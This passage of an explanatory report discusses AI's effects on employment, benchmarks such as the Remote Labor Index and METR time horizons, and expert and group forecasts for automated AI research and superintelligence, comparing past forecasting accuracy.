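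These results don't contradict the ADP study, because people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. They could have real trouble finding work without much effect on the national figures.

The latest figures are mixed. The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. But CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports that employment did not change much in any major industry.

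Employers are blaming AI for more of their layoffs. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts the job cuts American employers announce. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November and attributed 28% of them to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The companies blaming AI now include insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology companies.

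*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts from January to November, or 21% of the total. That is 160% more than in the same months of 2025, but fewer than one American job in a thousand. Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period. The attributions aren't very reliable, since a company may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising than that its sales are poor. But the figures also miss the jobs that companies never advertise, which is where the ADP data suggest most of the effect has been.

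So far, Amodei's forecast looks too high. For it to come true, unemployment would have to rise from 4% to at least 10%, putting about ten million more Americans out of work. The shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs widened by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, when his five-year forecast period ends. AI may not be the cause of all of it. The forecast could still come true if the effect speeds up.

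### How much paid work AI can do on its own

Employment figures show what companies have done with AI, which may be much less than it can do. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures ability more directly. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each on average. Clients paid around $600 for the average project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps among the fields. An AI agent attempts each whole project, and people judge whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

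When the test appeared in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that, eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Newer models have come out since.

A more than sixfold rise in eight months is very fast, but an agent that fails on five projects out of six can't replace a freelancer. The client doesn't know in advance which projects will succeed, so somebody has to check them all. Even a much higher score wouldn't show whether agents could take people's jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are clearly defined and mostly self-contained. Much of the work in an ordinary job is finding out what a client wants, remembering what went wrong last time and dealing with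 colleagues.

### Why small effects now don't rule out large ones later

The figures showing little disruption are good evidence that AI has not yet replaced large numbers of people. They are much weaker evidence against eventual full substitution, because Korinek and Suh's model also predicts little disruption, and even rising wages, until automation is well advanced.

If a job consists of ten equally long tasks and AI can do nine of them, one person can do the work of ten. If demand grows enough, the company may keep all its staff and pay them more. When AI learns the tenth task, the company no longer needs any of them, and nobody could have predicted this from the previous year's employment figures. In Restrepo's model, too, pay can drop suddenly for a group of workers when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

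Still, the calm is not evidence that a collapse is coming. The employment data don't show that AI will ever learn the tenth task, and the last tasks may well be the hardest. Tests of complete jobs are a better way to study whether it can than unemployment figures, because the question is about AI's abilities.

Even if AI could do every task, companies might take a long time to use it. The Yale researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *Study*, note that technological disruption at work has usually taken "decades, rather than months or years". A company has to reorganise its work, connect the AI to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade customers to accept the change. Automating manual work also requires building robots. Blumenfeld reports that Procter & Gamble plans to take until 2030 to cut the workforce that makes and ships its products by 20% to 30%.

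According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, about 53% of the population was using generative AI within three years, a faster rise than for the personal computer or the internet. But using a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a company around AI agents, and in Denmark widespread use changed people's tasks without changing their hours. The past may be a poor guide to what would happen if AI could do every job, because such an AI could also plan the reorganisation, write the connecting software and train the remaining staff. New companies could also start with hardly any employees and take business from the old ones.

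### Who would get the income

If full substitution happened, the economy could produce far more than it does now, so the problem would be distributing the output. Restrepo mentions two ways. A government could tax the owners of computing power and pay everyone a universal income. Or it could treat computing power as a public resource, like land or minerals, and pay everyone a share of what it earned.

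Either would require a tax system that doesn't rely mainly on wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 are wages, and the government collects 18 by taxing wages at 30%. If output doubles but wages fall to 20, the same tax brings in only 6, while many more people need help.

Korinek and Suh also consider slowing automation. This could benefit workers considerably, but the economy would lose a growing share of its potential output, and a country that did it alone might lose business to others. Reserving some jobs for people, such as judging, would have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Restrepo thinks a central question in a jagged transition is how workers can share the risk, since nobody knows whose job AI will be able to do next.

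None of these policies would replace what people get from work besides money. Restrepo's title, "We Won't Be Missed", refers to this loss. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the world he describes hardly anyone would notice.

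## When it might happen, and how the forecasts are made

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, and others don't expect superintelligence before the mid-2030s. They get their dates by extending a trend in what AI can do, modelling AI research, or asking experts.

### Extending a trend

Forecasters use METR's time horizon more than any other trend. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, has called it the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

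To find a model's time horizon, METR first hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon uses human time to measure how hard a task is, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

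Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's results for November 2026 on a new and harder set of tasks. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the wait for any longer horizon is

months = 3.6 × log₂(target in hours / 27)

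A month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is 2.6 doublings or a little over nine months away. A year of work, about 2,000 hours, is 6.2 doublings or 22 months away.

The dates depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update from January, gave slower rates for longer periods:

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | A month of work | A year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
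| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4.3 months | METR, models since 2023 | October 2027 | February 2029 |
| 6.5 months | METR, models since 2019 | April 2028 | March 2030 |

The doubling time also depends on which tasks are used. When METR revised its set in January, the figure for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Many of the human completion times are estimates. METR had timed people on only five of the set's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

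*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If the true horizon is 12 hours and not 27, every date in the top row is only about four months later. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

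A deeper problem is that doubling the length of a task may not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to thirty was much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship is fairly regular above half an hour, but it may not stay regular for tasks that take a year. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has steps known to be equal, so nobody can establish that ability is growing exponentially. This seems right about ability in general, but it matters less to an employer who wants to know when a model could do a particular month of work.

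*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, gives a reason to expect the trend to slow. It attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which at first used little of the developers' compute, so they could expand it very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. On this reasoning, the doubling time should return to about seven months by the end of 2027. METR's November figures showed no sign of this slowdown.

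### What a 27-hour horizon leaves out

A model that fails half the time isn't much use for work that nobody checks. If k in the formula is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon would then reach any given length seven months after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would reach it two years after, so AI would do a month of work with 99% reliability in the second half of 2029. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

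The failures are concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A company that learned which tasks it always succeeds at could safely hand those over.

The people METR times also start with no background knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster, so a task that counts as 27 hours might take them much less time. And the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check.

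Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how models did on tasks that need more judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so this ability is improving too. But no one can calculate a doubling time from these labels, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

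Results from real workplaces are also lower. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI has measured on its own staff's work.

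### Modelling AI research

Forecasters can't tell from time horizons alone when AI will take over AI research, because nobody knows how long the horizon has to be. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that horizons of about six months would be enough to double the speed of a company's research. METR's investigators found roughly that speed-up at Anthropic in October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about a day.

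The AI Futures Project tries to connect the two with a model of AI research. Early versions used an estimate of how long the horizon would have to be before a company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, first set this at three years of work at 80% reliability. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he newly estimated, that one judgement brings the date forward by about six months.

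By August the group doubted that any finite horizon would necessarily be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate the growth in uplift. They subtract 1 from the uplift to get the extra output that AI adds, then estimate how quickly it doubles. Suppose AI makes engineers three times as fast, so the extra output is 2, and it doubles every six months. After 18 months the extra output is 16 and engineers are 17 times as fast. This method still requires a judgment about how much uplift amounts to full automation, and the starting figure comes from people who tend to misjudge their own speed.

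In November the group changed its forecast sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of this by then. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over a team of the best human researchers with no AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

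They reached this partly through simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027. To get that date, they kept only the model's simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, then took the typical arrival date of the superhuman researcher in those futures.

Discarding simulations that don't match events is reasonable, but the ones kept here were among the model's most extreme runs, and they are the wrong ones to keep if the 1.7 figure is wrong. The total speed-up at Anthropic could plausibly be only 1.3, and outsiders can't check how METR reached its estimate because of Anthropic's redactions. The simpler methods aren't a very independent check, since some extend Anthropic's own figures and others use the same METR result.

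Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He points out that small differences in how fast exponential progress accelerates can shift the arrival date a lot. He also thinks people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

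### How AI 2027 compares with events

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Many readers took this as a prediction that it would all happen in 2027. The group later explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year, but that its medians were somewhat later. A forecast's most likely year can come before its median. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year less, and the years after 2027 more than 50% in total, then 2027 is the most likely year but is still probably too early.

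In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. On the quantitative predictions, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they revised to about 75% in July 2026. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At the 65% pace, the period from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before allowing for any help from AI, they expected slower growth in compute and staff to push this period later.

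The November update complicates this, because Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to the speed of research is five months ahead of the scenario. AI would then be less capable than in the scenario but already more useful to researchers. This could mean that research needs less capable AI than the group assumed, or that METR's estimate is too high.

### Asking experts

In the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When researchers were asked the same question a year earlier, the date was 2060.

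Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the answer was 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so this date shouldn't be later than the one for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Perhaps people imagine test questions when they read "task" and a nurse or a plumber when they read "occupation". A forecast that moves by seven decades with the wording is a poor guide to which decade to expect. The respondents also answered in 2023, before the first reasoning models, so their answers are poor evidence of what researchers think now.

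The Forecasting Research Institute tries to get more careful answers by repeatedly putting detailed questions to the same panel of more than 300 experts. In an early round in 2025, the experts read three descriptions of the world in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI does years of research in days or weeks and is a better software engineer than anyone. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The average expert predicted that in 2030, 23% of the panel would choose the rapid description as the closest to what had happened, and 28% would choose the slow one. The institute asked about the panel's future verdict so that the predictions could eventually be scored.

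Surveys give little information about respondents' reasons, so for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 doubted that growth would be explosive, most often because of limits on compute. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

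People at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics described a culture in which talk of an intelligence explosion could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and that believers tend to leave universities for those companies. It is hard to know which group to trust, because each knows more than the other about some things and has a motive to lean one way.

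The sample can't settle the question, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and some came through personal contacts. One participant, a company researcher, suggested watching for a 40-hour time horizon, which was then perhaps five doublings away. At METR's November rate, public models would reach it in two months.

### What the current forecasts refer to

Most of the well-known forecasts from autumn 2026 give early dates, but for different events. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, gave his forecast in lectures and an interview that Mowshowitz and Forbes Australia covered. Demis Hassabis's forecast appeared in the Free Press Journal in October. In November, Digg reported the forecast of Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Lambert's *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

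| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takes control from people | Could happen within 6 to 12 months; a high risk within three years |
| AI Futures Project | AI makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Probably in 2027 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", able to do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
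| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Ngo | Superintelligence | Not within eight years |

Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts seem to differ by a year or so, but Hassabis suggests a much harder test, which an AI could fail even if it passed Legg's. The test is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which very few physicists could have done.

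Christiano's figures are the easiest to misread because he is describing a risk, which can be worth acting on even when it is far from the most likely outcome. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further than anyone in the table by saying that we are already "in the singularity", according to Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). He is very unlikely to have meant that AI now improves itself without people, because OpenAI still employs many researchers.

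Patel has changed his forecast more than most. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI may be only months, and at most a couple of years, from matching the best human AI researchers. He cites the advances in mathematics as an important reason, along with evidence of how heavily companies already rely on AI. At OpenAI, for example, the researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer.

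When three researchers discussed dates on Patel's podcast, he asked them about several events separately, which makes their answers easier to compare. Lambert had an AI model summarise them:

| | Remote worker who can do ordinary office work for a month | AI researchers ten times as productive | Better than top experts at all computer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | About 1 year, for an uneven version | About 2 years | 3 to 4 years |
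| Beren Millidge | About 3 years | Finds 2 years plausible | About 5 years, perhaps longer for every field |
| Charlie O'Neill | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 years | 5 to 10 years |

O'Neill and Cotra nearly agree about office work but disagree about research. O'Neill thinks a tenfold gain for researchers is hard because someone has to absorb the results and decide which experiment to run next. Cotra has calculated that Anthropic's researchers may already have a roughly tenfold uplift. They can hardly be describing the same thing, and until someone defines "ten times as productive" more precisely, the date for reaching it could be years away or already past.

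### Why sceptics expect it to take longer

Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to help companies keep up the current pace of progress as costs rise, but doubts that it will cause runaway acceleration. He thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow, that each extra agent adds less than the last, and that chips and politics will remain obstacles. He also doubts that companies preparing to go public can keep devoting the same proportion of their growing compute to internal research.

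Lambert expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times as fast in the near future, but he thinks understanding will stay slow, because scientists have to form hypotheses, build up intuition and persuade one another. Patel would presumably reply that an AI company can use a better training method even if nobody understands it. Lambert says he would change his mind if AI began to make fundamental, imaginative breakthroughs of its own.

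Ngo predicts that people who expect superintelligence soon will turn out "directionally correct" but "factually wrong". On this view, the world will change so fast that they will feel vindicated, even though superintelligence won't have arrived. The prediction is hard to test before 2034 because both sides expect rapid progress in the meantime.

Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, disagrees with Patel less about when human-level AI will arrive than about whether today's methods can produce it. He argues that language models don't learn how the physical world works and can't plan properly, and he left Meta in late 2025 to build systems that learn models of the world from video and other sensory data. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and the early part of that range overlaps with Patel's forecast.

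The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data. In 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include understanding a new film, writing a Pulitzer-quality book, making a Nobel-quality discovery and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. AI has since made great progress on the last of these. The bet is a useful model for other forecasters because it specifies the tasks, the date and the judges in advance.

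In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products and getting people to adopt them, and think that better models won't remove the constraints that limit how fast the later stages can happen. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. A hospital can't let AI make decisions until it has evidence that the AI is safe, and collecting that evidence takes time.

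This forecast is about AI's effects on the world, so it could be right even if AI takes over AI research in 2027. It applies least well to AI companies, which can adopt a new model on the day they finish it and test most of its work on their own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will gain the general superiority that people mean by superintelligence. According to Newsroom America, when METR published its November results, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work was needed.

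In *「超知能」近づく？*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) dismiss talk of approaching superintelligence as marketing. They argue that AI's mathematical results in the summer of 2026 were less novel than they looked. That objection is harder to apply to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years.

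### How good the forecasters have been

The founders of the field were far too optimistic. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a two-month project for the summer of 1956, with topics including programming languages, neural networks and "self-improvement" by machines. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person can. He had seen early programs prove theorems in logic and assumed that everything else would follow at a similar pace. Some of today's forecasts similarly extrapolate from tasks that a computer can check to tasks that need judgement, although far more evidence supports them.

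Forecasters have also sometimes expected too much of recent AI. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there were fairly good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. The new GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours.

More often, though, forecasters have expected too little progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records on other subjects, put it at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters usually do well on subjects such as elections and wars by assuming that things will change slowly, but that assumption works badly for a technology improving this fast.

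*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The new tasks make the comparison inexact, but the January forecast now looks quite good, and the mistake may have been to abandon it after one surprising result.

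Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Multiplying Hassabis's forecast of two to three years by the same factor of one to three would put AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. This range is only a rough guide, because Todd's rule comes from a short period of unusually rapid progress and from predictions about much smaller steps than AGI.
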